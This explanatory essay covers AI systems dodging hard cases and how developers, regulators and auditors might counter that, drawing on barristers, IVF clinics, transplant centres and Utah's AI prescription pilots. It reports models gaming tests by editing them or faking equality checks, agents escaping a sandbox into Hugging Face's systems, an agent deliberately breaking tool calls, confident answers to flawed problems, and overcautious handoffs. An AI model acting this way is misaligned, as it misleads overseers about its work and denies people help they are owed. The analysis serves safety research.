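Rejecting images can still distort the accuracy figures if developers calculate them only on readable ones, because this leaves out the patients who are hardest to photograph. Rejecting a blurred image may be the safest choice, since a patient whose disease is missed can lose their sight. But it helps the patient only if the nurse can take a better picture or the patient reaches the specialist.

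## Remedies that change how cases are assigned and scored

Employers and regulators have tried to stop professionals from turning away hard cases by taking away their choice of cases, counting the people nobody served, adjusting results for difficulty, paying more for difficult work, and recording every refusal. Developers can do the same with AI, and some of these remedies should work better there because a developer can give the same case to many copies of a model. But a model that cannot decline may bluff or cheat, and some cases, such as a patient's year of treatment, cannot be repeated.

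### Removing the choice of case

Barristers, who argue cases in the courts of England and Wales, work under a "cab-rank rule". Like a taxi driver at the front of a queue, a barrister must normally take the next client if the work is in their field, they are free and the fee is reasonable. The rule mainly protects unpopular clients, but it should also stop barristers from turning down weak cases to preserve a record of wins.

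Critics doubt that the cab-rank rule does much. In 2023 the Legal Services Board, which oversees lawyers' regulators, discussed a paper that said barristers could avoid the rule relatively easily, as Legal Futures reported in *"Relatively straightforward" for barristers to avoid cab-rank rule*. A client who hears that a barrister's diary is full has no way to check. According to the paper, regulators had rarely, if ever, enforced the rule. An earlier paper, the Legal Services Board's *Research into BSB cab rank rule*, mentions one known example of enforcement, from 2006. It also notes that the research behind the criticism relied on theory and a few interviews.

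The Bar Standards Board (2013), which regulates barristers, commissioned its own report and concluded that dropping the rule would threaten access to justice. The Bar Council, which represents barristers, responded to the later criticism by saying barristers take the obligation very seriously, according to Legal Futures' *Bar Council*. Barristers may well follow the rule out of professional duty, without enforcement. But unless somebody records refusals, it's hard to know how often they follow it.

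Developers can enforce random assignment more easily with AI agents than with people. Instead of showing a coding agent ten bugs and letting it choose, the software can pick one at random. The agent has no scheduling conflicts to use as an excuse, and if it reports that a tool is missing, the developer can check. Random assignment also makes it fairer to compare two agents, because over time both get a similar mix of cases. But when agents have different strengths, some requests will go to an agent that is bad at them. A developer could limit this by assigning only a tenth of cases at random and using those to measure performance.

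However, assigning a case doesn't guarantee effort. A barrister can prepare badly for an unwanted client, and a model can run one search and report that there is nothing to find. Composer, for example, made its broken tool calls on tasks that users had already given it.

### What models do when they can't stop

Some cases can't be solved honestly, and an agent that has to keep trying may look for a way to cheat. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this by changing the tests in existing programming tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. For example, if a function should return 2 for a certain input, the changed test might require 3. No honest solution can pass, so every pass counts as cheating. The researchers told the models not to modify any tests, and to stop and explain if they found a flawed one. But the software kept the models going for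 a fixed number of turns and returned their failures to them.

One set of tasks, based on real bug reports, included pairs of tests that contradicted each other. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on these tasks 54% of the time, and its o3 model 49%. Some models edited the tests. GPT-5 once wrote an object that counted as equal to any text, so that two contradictory tests both passed. When models could end a run by submitting a phrase that flagged the task for a human, cheating fell to 9% for GPT-5 and 12% for o3, but it fell much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Performance on the original, solvable tasks dropped slightly.

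The exact rates are uncertain. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which reused the benchmark, excluded 66 of the 348 tasks with contradictory tests because their altered test files were broken (some didn't compile, for example). Broken files are unlikely to explain such a large drop, since the models faced the same kind of tasks with and without the option to stop.

Unlike an impossible task, a hard case has some chance of honest success. Zhong and colleagues expected models to cheat more on the impossible versions of harder tasks, but the models cheated less. Their results show that models often cheat when there is no honest way to pass and no easy way out, but they don't show that difficulty makes models cheat.

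Models that have no way to decline a task can also give confident answers to problems that can't be solved as stated. The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems* (2026) describes a test that includes math problems with missing assumptions or contradictions, for which a model gets credit only if it names the flaw. The best model, GLM-5, did this on nearly half of them, and the Qwen3 models did it on less than 3%.

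A newer experiment suggests that giving models a way to report faults works better when it comes with a clear rule. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) gave eight models nine programming problems that were solvable but had faulty checkers. The models cheated in 23.6% of runs. This fell to 15.0% when they had a tool for reporting faults, 9.7% when they had a written policy against cheating, and 5.3% when they had both. With both, six of the eight models stopped cheating altogether. Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated more with the tool alone than with neither.

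The models don't seem to have used the reports to give up. They solved about as many problems with the tool and policy (52.5%) as without them (50.6%), and 153 of their 154 reports named the real fault. Gemini 3.1 Pro filed a report in more than half of its runs, and those runs were longer than its others. However, nine problems is a small sample. The instructions also said that reporting was always preferable to gaming the tests, so Gomez can't separate the effect of the tool from that of this advice.

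An exit can be costly when the agent has to judge for itself whether to go on. Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *DMAIC-Bench*, tested 13 models on data-analysis projects, mostly from industry. A failed check in these projects means that the next step would be invalid. If a measuring instrument is too imprecise, for example, there is no point in analyzing its measurements. Each such case has a counterpart in which the check succeeds and the agent should continue. The researchers ran the tasks with ordinary instructions and again with a note that a justified stop counts as finishing and that invalid work earns nothing. The results for three of the models were:

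| | Right when it should stop or change course | Same, with permission to stop | Right when it should continue | Same, with permission to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23% | 79% | 82% | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23% | 23% | 79% | 77% |

GPT-6 Astra was the only one of the 13 to get above 50% on stopping. The permission also made it worse at continuing, so with these figures it increases the number of right decisions only if more than about 21% of decisions call for a stop or a change of course. The share in the benchmark is 17%, and Astra's total fell slightly, from about 215 right decisions out of 300 to about 207. The permission can still be an improvement if acting on invalid data does more harm than stopping too early. The scoring also counts any invalid calculation as an error, even if the agent's final report ignores the result.

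The most serious failure of this kind happened at OpenAI in July 2026. During internal tests of hacking ability, its agents broke out of their isolated computers and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the causes. The tests included 898 tasks, 198 of which none of the company's models had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. Missing safeguards and very long reasoning also contributed, so a safe exit might not have prevented the break-in.

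OpenAI increasingly uses graders that reward a model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. These graders could bring back hard-case avoidance if the model learns to call hard tasks broken. The developer therefore has to decide how to score a case that the agent declines.

### Counting everyone offered

Fertility clinics have a similar problem with their success rates. Suppose 100 patients start a cycle of IVF, 70 have an embryo transferred to the womb, and 28 have a baby. The clinic can advertise a success rate of 40% per transfer or 28% per cycle started. *Direct-to-consumer advertising of success rates for medically assisted reproduction*, a review of clinic websites, found that clinics reporting pregnancies most often counted them per transfer. It cites the argument for counting per cycle started, which includes everyone who begins treatment.

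Even official figures can leave patients out. US rules let fertility clinics omit cycles in which they froze all the embryos, and *Effect of Embryo Banking on U.S. National Assisted Reproductive Technology* argues that this made it hard to track what happened to patients. The number of these cycles rose by 902% between 2012 and 2021, according to figures discussed by Hill, Kawwass and Eaton (2026) in *Don't panic*. They lead a professional society for the field and dispute that freezing embryos is bad for patients. Even when freezing is good medicine, it can leave a cycle without a result in the statistics.

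Counting from the start of treatment may also lead clinics to select patients earlier, before treatment begins. *Public reporting of IVF outcomes influences medical decision-making and physician training*, a survey of fertility specialists, suggests that some deny care to patients with poor chances, partly because they worry about canceled cycles. Patients who are never treated can't have canceled cycles, so the count would have to include everyone who asked for treatment to remove this incentive.

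AI developers can usually count refusals, broken tool calls and abandoned sessions as cases without a success, because their software logs a request before the model acts on it. Cursor did this with Composer's broken calls. The agent can then no longer improve its success rate by declining requests.

The developer can also count requests that someone else solves after the agent declines them. In the help desk example, a human colleague might solve 15 of the hard requests that the agent declined. Declining would then score 91 if every solved request counts, but only 76 if just the agent's own successes count, compared with 84 for trying everything. Counting every solved request is closer to what customers care about, but it would also reward an agent for handing easy requests to a person, so the developer would need to deduct points for the person's time.

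Simply counting every task also has problems, as benchmarks for agents show. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that these benchmarks usually give no credit for a justified pause, so an agent with missing information may score better by guessing. Benchmarks can also give credit to an agent that does nothing. On τ-bench, a test of agents that use tools, an agent that only returned empty responses scored 38%, more than GPT-4o, because the grader checked only whether the outcome matched the expected one.

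A log of requests also omits people who have stopped making them. To include struggling learners who have quit, for example, a language app company has to count everyone who enrolled, not just those who took this month's lesson.

### Adjusting for difficulty with a reference model

Case-mix adjustment left New York's surgeons some room to pick their patients, because the surgeons could see things missing from the records. A developer can avoid this problem by having a reference model, such as a frozen earlier version of the agent, attempt the same cases. The reference model faces everything that makes a case hard, including details that nobody recorded.

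Suppose an agent solves 90% of easy cases and 30% of hard ones, and the reference model solves 85% and 20%. The agent can take either a mixed set of 100 cases or 100 easy ones:

| | 60 easy and 40 hard cases | 100 easy cases |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's expected successes | 54 + 12 = 66 | 90 |
| Reference model's expected successes | 51 + 8 = 59 | 85 |
| Difference | +7 | +5 |

The agent has a much higher success rate on the easy cases than on the mixed set, but its lead over the reference model is slightly larger on the mixed set, because that lead is ten percentage points on hard cases and only five on easy ones.

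The developer can estimate the reference model's chance of success on each case by running the model several times. Ten runs give only a rough estimate. If the true chance is 10%, for example, all ten will fail about 35% of the time. But as long as the agent can't see the estimates, it can't pick the cases where they are wrong in its favor, so the errors tend to cancel out over many cases.

The developer also has to score declined cases. Let p be the agent's chance of success and q the reference model's, so that attempting a case scores p − q on average. If declining scores 0, the agent does best by declining whenever the reference model is better at the case, which is sensible if the reference model then takes over. If nobody takes over, the developer can count the declined case as a failure, which scores −q. Attempting the case then scores p more than declining on average, so any chance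 of success makes it worth trying, as with Cursor's fix for broken calls. Where a failed attempt does more harm than no attempt, this rule would be wrong unless the developer also subtracted that harm.

The method stops working once the agent is much more capable than the reference model. If the agent fixes one bug 50% of the time and another 5% of the time, and the reference model never fixes either, the adjustment is zero for both and the agent again scores higher on average by choosing the easier bug. The developer therefore has to replace the reference model as the agent improves.

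A reference model can also share the agent's weaknesses. If both handle requests in a less widely used language badly, those requests look inherently hard, and the adjustment excuses poor service that better training could fix. A reference model that cheats will make an impossible task look easy, which penalizes an agent that honestly reports the fault in the task.

### Results that can't be rerun

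All of this depends on being able to restart the case. A developer can restore a broken program and let another model try, but a learner who has spent a year with one tutor can't go back and spend it with another. The best form of adjustment therefore can't be used for the delayed human outcomes that Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from.

Simulation can only partly substitute for real users. Jackson and colleagues write that the computer Composer works on is much easier to simulate than the person directing it, which is one reason Cursor trains on real users. They expect feedback on longer tasks to be less frequent but clearer, because the user judges a finished result. Less frequent feedback would leave fewer results for estimating how hard each kind of case is.

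The developer can still assign people at random to the agent or the reference model and compare the groups. Suppose each model tutors half of 400 learners, and a fifth of the learners in each group are hard to teach. Each model then has 40 hard cases. If about 30% of these learners pass the exam, the difference in pass rates between the two groups has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points, so the comparison would detect only a very large difference. With programming tasks, the developer could run both models more times to reduce this error.

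A group comparison also can't show how likely a particular learner was to pass. The developer has to predict that from records such as earlier grades, as New York did with its patients. A tutor that notices something the records don't include, such as that a learner has stopped doing homework, could still gain by dropping that learner.

### Paying more for hard cases

Extra pay can give a professional a reason to take a hard case even when results are poorly adjusted for difficulty. For example, the US government pays private insurers more for Medicare members who have more serious diagnoses on record, which gives insurers less reason to avoid sick people. It also gives them a reason to record every diagnosis they can, and they record more than doctors in traditional Medicare do for similar patients.

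An AI that reports how hard its own cases are would have the same opportunity. Suppose success earns 3 points on a case labeled hard and 1 point on a case labeled easy. In the ten-case example, the agent has a 0.3 chance of success on a hard case and a 0.9 chance on an easy one. With honest labels, both kinds earn 0.9 points on average, so the agent has no reason to avoid the hard ones. But if the agent writes the labels, it can call an easy case hard and earn an average of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points. Easy cases are then worth three times as much as hard ones, as they would be without the bonus.

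Scoring the agent's confidence against its results, as in the experiments on abstention, discourages false labels only if the penalty is large enough. With the Brier score, reporting 30% confidence on a case that the agent solves 90% of the time raises its average penalty by (0.9 − 0.3)² = 0.36, but the false label earns it an extra 1.8.

Difficulty labels are safer if they come from a reference model whose own reward doesn't depend on them. If they came from the agent's earlier results, the agent could fail now to increase its later rewards. But even with a reference model, the highest rewards go to cases the reference model never solves, and some of those will be impossible or have broken tests. An agent that cheated on these cases would receive a large bonus, so the developer should cap the bonus and check how the agent succeeded.

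When outcomes are delayed, there may be no independent label. For example, a tutoring agent might give each new learner a placement test. If the agent is rewarded more for teaching weak learners, it gains by giving a confusing test that makes everyone look weak. To prevent this, someone else has to assess learners before the agent meets them.

### Recording and reviewing refusals

Organ transplantation is a good example of what can be learned from recording refusals. When a donor kidney becomes available in the US, transplant centers receive offers for their patients, and a national system records whether they accept or refuse. *Quantifying Center-level Aggressiveness in Transplanting Suboptimal, Deceased Donor Kidneys* uses these records to compare how willing centers are to accept lower-quality kidneys. It covers only donors who had at least one kidney transplanted, which leaves out donors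 whose kidneys nobody could use. *Characterization of Transplant Center Decisions to Allocate Kidneys* uses similar records to study how often centers pass over patients at the top of the waiting list.

Brazil's records also include reasons for refusals. *Analysis of outcomes and reasons for refusing organs* counts 22,824 organ offers between 2014 and 2021, and transplant teams refused 63% of them. It sorts the refusals by cause, such as logistics or the condition of the donor or recipient. These categories are too broad to separate a sound medical judgment from a wish to protect a success rate. Counting acceptances isn't enough either, because 24% of the organs that teams accepted were never implanted.

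These studies make refusals easier to compare, but they don't test whether keeping records makes centers refuse less. A developer can go further and estimate how many declined requests an agent could have solved, by having a copy of the agent attempt a random sample of them in a test environment. If the agent declines 500 requests a month and the copy solves 20 out of a sample of 50, the agent could probably have solved about 200 of the 500, or between 130 and 270 allowing for chance. The developer can then check whether the users who were refused got help elsewhere. The study of the collapse into refusal used a similar check when it forced its model to answer.

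The copy might not try as hard as it could, which would make the refusals look justified, so it helps to have a different model attempt the same cases. Some refusals are easier to check than others. The reports in Gomez's experiment described a specific fault in the checker, which a reviewer could verify without solving the problem. If an agent only claims that a task is too difficult, a reviewer has to attempt the task to test the claim.

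This kind of review works best for tasks that a copy can start from the same point, such as fixing a bug or answering a factual question. In a conversation, the copy can produce a different reply, but nobody can see how the user would have reacted. Penalizing refusals could also lead an agent to give poor answers that look complete, so the developer should rerun some of the cases the agent reported as finished.

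## Remedies that depend on licensing, audits or reputation

A developer can assign cases at random or change a scoring rule alone. Other remedies depend on outsiders, such as a medical board that can take away a doctor's licence, an auditor who looks for patients a clinic turned away, or a public that hears about bad surgeons. Licensing and reputation also rely on the professional having something to lose, and it isn't obvious that an AI model does.

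### Who would hold an AI's licence

A licence influences a doctor's behavior because it belongs to one person for a whole career. Doctors who lose it lose their income and can't start again under another name. The licence also comes with duties. In the US, a doctor generally can't drop a patient without giving them notice and time to find someone else.

The duty not to abandon patients is a limited remedy for hard-case avoidance because it protects only people who already have a doctor. Outside emergencies, doctors are mostly free to decline new patients. New York's heart surgeons were licensed, yet some probably still turned away very sick patients. To prevent that, a licence would need to include a duty to accept cases, like the barristers' cab-rank rule.

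An AI model has no career that a suspension could damage. If a regulator suspended one copy of a model for dropping difficult patients, the other copies would keep dropping them, because they share the same weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Suspending every copy would work, but it would cut off all the model's patients at once. The developer could also release a slightly retrained version and argue that it was a different model. Cursor can update Composer, its coding model, every five hours. At that rate, a version that dropped patients might be replaced before anyone complained about it.

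A company is a more sensible licence holder than a model version because it lasts longer and has revenue to lose. An Iowa bill would license the company that operates a clinical AI and create a "board of autonomous medical practice" to regulate it (BillTrack50, *IA HSB766*, 2026). The *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill from ALEC, a group that drafts legislation for US states, would regulate the service, whatever software provides it.

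Other US bills would place the responsibility elsewhere. The Healthy Technology Act would let an AI count as a prescriber if a state authorized it and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it (Office of Representative David Schweikert, *Bill would allow AIs to prescribe FDA-approved drugs*). PolicySoup's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025) lists the bill as still in committee. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB2993* (2026) would penalize doctors who let an AI prescribe without keeping full control. A Delaware bill described by the American College of Surgeons (2026) would bar nonhuman entities from holding medical or nursing licences.

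| Bill | Who would answer for the AI | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy Technology Act (US Congress) | Not specified; the AI itself could qualify as a prescriber | House committee |
| Iowa HSB 766 | The company operating the AI | Committee, March 2026 |
| Illinois SB 2993 | The doctor who lets the AI prescribe | Senate committee, February 2026 |
| Delaware HB 191 | Human licence holders only | Passed the House; Senate committee, January 2026 |

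Neither of the federal bill's two conditions concerns which patients an AI may turn away. The Illinois and Delaware bills are about who may practice or prescribe.

Some proposals would have AI earn independence the way people do. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck that officials showed to the state's medical board, lists a "digital residency" among the long-term options, with the state monitoring the system as hospitals monitor trainee doctors. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), another model bill, points out that nurse practitioners and physician assistants also started with supervised practice. Unlike a nurse practitioner, however, a model can be retrained into a different system the day after it qualifies, so a regulator would have to freeze the approved version or test each new one. With a training cycle like Composer's, a model would go through about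 1,000 versions in seven months.

### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah has gone further than these bills by letting AI systems prescribe under temporary agreements. In January 2026 it announced a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs. The system can't start treatments, change doses or handle controlled substances.

Rather than license Doctronic's system, Utah promised not to enforce certain professional rules for 12 months under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025. Federal law still applies, and a law professor quoted in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) asks whether systems like these need FDA approval as medical devices. The FDA has signaled that it doesn't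 plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic's initial term ended in October 2026, and it isn't clear whether the state has extended it.

In the Doctronic agreement, the state's licensing division promises not to enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against a doctor who is involved only as the named prescriber and doesn't deal with the patient directly. Such a doctor has little reason to fear losing their licence over the AI's decisions. This is hard to square with the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which says that every prescription goes out under a human doctor's licence and describes the licensing standards for the responsible clinicians as "untouched".

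The sanctions therefore fall mainly on the company. The state can end the agreement at any time, patients can still sue, and the office requires companies in its prescribing pilots to carry malpractice insurance or insure themselves.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board, which would normally advise on doctors' conduct, had little influence at first. The board (2026) complained that it learned of the agreement only after it was made, and 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) because a doctor was still checking every renewal, and noted that the board's role is advisory. The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

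The agreement lists cases that the AI must pass to a doctor, such as those with conflicting information or possible complications. It doesn't specify when the AI must accept a patient, and it doesn't limit how many patients the AI may pass on. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that the state approved three more health pilots in October 2026. Nolla Health's pilot, one of the three, covers first prescriptions for acne but excludes severe acne. The state also keeps patients with unstable conditions out of its pilots.

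Utah is telling its AI systems to decline hard cases. That is justified abstention as long as a doctor takes over. Nolla hopes its app will give dermatologists more time for complex patients. But doctors are scarce in much of the state. The Utah Department of Commerce estimates that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate mental health care, and one of the pilots renews psychiatric medication. A handoff may be little better than a refusal for a patient who has no doctor to go to.

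Lawsuits could give companies further reason to have their AI turn away hard cases. A patient harmed by a bad prescription renewal can sue, but someone the AI turned away usually has a weaker claim, because no treatment had begun. As with the penalty for errors in Chow's rule, larger damages mean the AI has to be surer before accepting a case is worthwhile. In the first half of 2026, many states considered bills on liability for harm from AI, but none passed, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026).

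### What an auditor would sample and compare

Audits of professionals work best when someone other than the professionals keeps part of the record. Dranove and colleagues, for example, used Medicare's records to look for heart patients whom surgeons had passed over. Software can log requests more completely than a hospital can, but the company under review usually owns the log.

That company also decides what counts as a request. If Doctronic's system can't match a patient's name to the photographed prescription label, the patient gets a message that it can't help and an email address for technical support. The agreement requires monthly counts of accepted and denied requests, but it doesn't specify whether these patients count as denied. If they don't, a patient with a damaged label or a new surname could be left out of the counts without anyone intending it.

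An auditor of a service like this could do four things:

- Count the people who tried. Doctronic planned to use an outside company to verify identities. If that company verified 1,000 people and Doctronic reported 900 accepted and denied requests, the auditor could ask what happened to the other 100.
- Sample declined and accepted cases separately, and have independent doctors judge each one before they see the AI's decision.
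- Compare refusal rates between groups of patients, such as English and Spanish speakers, who take the same drug and are about equally ill. This requires medical records. In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) was still weighing whether Doctronic's system should have to consult them.
- Check pharmacy records to see whether the people the AI declined got their medicine elsewhere.

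Audit samples have to be large enough to give useful estimates for the groups that matter. If 31% of handoffs are unnecessary, a random sample of 200 handoffs will estimate that rate to within about 6 percentage points. If only 20 of the 200 involve Spanish speakers, the margin of error for that group is about 20 points, so the auditor should deliberately sample more of their handoffs.

Doctronic's first results show why an auditor needs both the cases an AI handles and those it hands off. The AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests and passed 28% to a doctor. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. They judged 31% of the handoffs, or about nine of every 100 requests, overly cautious.

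The state requires a system to reach a set rate of agreement with doctors before it can work with less supervision. Suppose a company tried to reach that rate by having its AI pass on 12 more doubtful cases out of every 100, and doctors would have approved seven of them. Starting from figures close to Doctronic's, the results would be:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Renewals recommended by the AI | 72 | 60 |
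| Doctors agree with the renewal | 66 (92%) | 59 (98%) |
| Cases passed to a doctor | 28 | 40 |
| Doctors agree with the handoff | 19 (68%) | 24 (60%) |

The agreement rate on renewals looks much better, even though the AI has become no better at judging cases and seven more patients wait for a doctor unnecessarily. Only the last row shows this. Utah's agreement requires Doctronic to report both rates, which is a strength.

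There is no sign that Doctronic has done this. It has no obvious gain from needless handoffs, and one of its founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can adjust the system to approve more. The state office called overcaution in a new system "appropriate and welcome", TechTarget reports, but wants to reduce it in the long term if that can be done safely.

Utah has also closed off one way of qualifying on easy cases. Doctronic could originally move to lighter supervision after 250 prescriptions of any kind, so prescriptions for simple allergy pills could have counted toward permission to renew heart drugs with less checking. Now it must reach 250 separately for each group of drugs. Patients within a group still differ, so a company could in principle reach 250 with the healthiest ones.

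### Why the developer's own records aren't enough

A developer that benefits from a high success rate also chooses what to log, how to classify a refusal and which figures to publish. These choices can conceal avoidance even if the developer falsifies nothing. Cursor wasn't trying to hide Composer's failures when it discarded examples with broken tool calls, but the avoidance was happening in those examples.

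Doctronic's early figures came from its own doctors. Utah has started an independent review and asked for outside validation of the reported data. Carney and Tipton, writing for the American College of Physicians, want independently validated evidence that renewals are safe and fair before the AI works without a doctor's approval.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported that the state and the company had agreed to focus on safety first and measure effects on particular groups of patients later. This order is sensible for catching dangerous prescriptions, but it postpones the comparisons between patient groups that would be most likely to reveal hard-case avoidance.

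Current law requires only parts of such an audit. Utah's statute requires the state office to audit companies, but only those with an agreement in force. The European Union's AI Act, which is taking effect in stages, requires high-risk systems to log events automatically and providers to keep the logs for at least six months. It doesn't specifically require a list of people the system declined to help, and for many high-risk uses developers can assess their own compliance. The Mississippi Legislature's *House Bill 1717* (2026), as introduced, would require tamper-resistant logs that identify the clinician who reviewed an AI's output. Such a log could show who approved a treatment plan but omit patients who never got one.

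An audit can catch avoidance only if a regulator or a large buyer, such as an insurer, demands the full list of cases and chooses the auditor. An auditor chosen and paid by the company has a reason to please the company.

### Whose reputation is at stake

Reputation affects people who expect to keep working under the same name. It can discourage careless work, but published results can also make professionals choosier about which cases they take, as the surgeons' report cards probably did. A rating can have both effects on an AI service.

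A model's good reputation benefits its developer, because customers who like one model may buy the next, and it also benefits the firm that deploys the model. It benefits the model itself only if somebody connects the reputation to the model's training or to the work it gets. When an airline's chat assistant refuses a complicated refund, the passenger will probably blame the airline and may not know who made the model. The refusal could come from the model's training or from the airline's instructions, so a single star rating can't show whether the developer or the airline should fix it.

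Published figures are also easy to compare unfairly. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's treatment recommendations, while Doctronic's figure for renewals is 91%. The difference could mislead someone choosing between the two companies, because Nolla's pilot covers mild acne and Doctronic's covers about 190 drugs, including treatments for heart failure and diabetes.

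A useful task-level rating would record every case the service was offered, how difficult someone else had judged it to be beforehand, and whether the AI attempted it, declined it or handed it over. It would also record what happened to the person afterwards, which version of the model was running and what instructions the deploying firm had given it. Without the last two, a firm could tell its assistant to refuse refunds, and the developer would get the bad rating.

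Frequent updates make such ratings hard to estimate accurately. Suppose a service handles 1,000 cases a day, 5% of them hard, and replaces its model every five hours. Each version then gets about ten hard cases. If it solves 30% of them, the margin of error is around 28 percentage points, so the rating is almost useless for judging how that version treats hard cases. Combining the results of many versions solves this but lets a worse new version benefit from its predecessors' record.

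A marketplace could reduce the incentive to pick easy work by basing part of each agent's rating on cases that the marketplace assigns. Chiu and colleagues do something similar in AI-Work, the simulated job market, where they update an agent's reputation for a type of job with a benchmark test after the agent trains. An agent can't improve that score by bidding only on easy jobs. Someone independent would have to write the tests and keep them secret, because developers could otherwise train their models on them.

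### Institutions as designs for AI training

The AI researcher Beren argues for building procedures much like those of courts and auditors into training. Beren's main concern is cheating on impossible tasks, and the proposal lets the agent appeal by stopping and reporting that a task is impossible. The agent must attach evidence that someone can check, such as proof that a required file is missing, and state how likely the appeal is to succeed.

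A separate judge then decides the appeal. If it succeeds, the trainer resets the task. If it fails, the original reward stands, so an agent can't escape a hard task by claiming it is impossible unless it fools the judge. The agent also earns a score for the accuracy of its stated probability. To catch agents that keep quiet about broken tasks, the trainer sometimes forces an appeal at a random moment and checks whether the agent should have made one on its own. Judges can form a first opinion before they read the agent's argument, which makes them harder to persuade. Random audits check for mistakes that everyone missed.

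The opposing view is that human institutions depend on people's self-interest. A doctor behaves well partly from fear of losing a livelihood, but a model has no salary, family or retirement to worry about. On this view, an AI licence or public rating copies a human institution without the self-interest that makes it work.

This objection is strong against licensing a model, but weaker against Beren's proposal. Training changes what a model does whether or not the model cares about anything, so an appeal procedure can work even if the model fears nothing. Once the weights are fixed, though, a penalty changes nothing until the developer retrains or withdraws the model, so the penalty has to matter to the developer. Some models may respond to a warning about their rating anyway, but they might do so by avoiding difficult cases.

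Beren acknowledges that the highest judge in such a system can also be wrong, and suggests putting a human at the end of the chain. The system has a further problem when the hard cases are people. A judge can check a broken test if an agent appeals against it, but no judge in the training process sees a learner who has quit a language app. To find that learner, someone outside the company needs the authority to demand its enrollment records.
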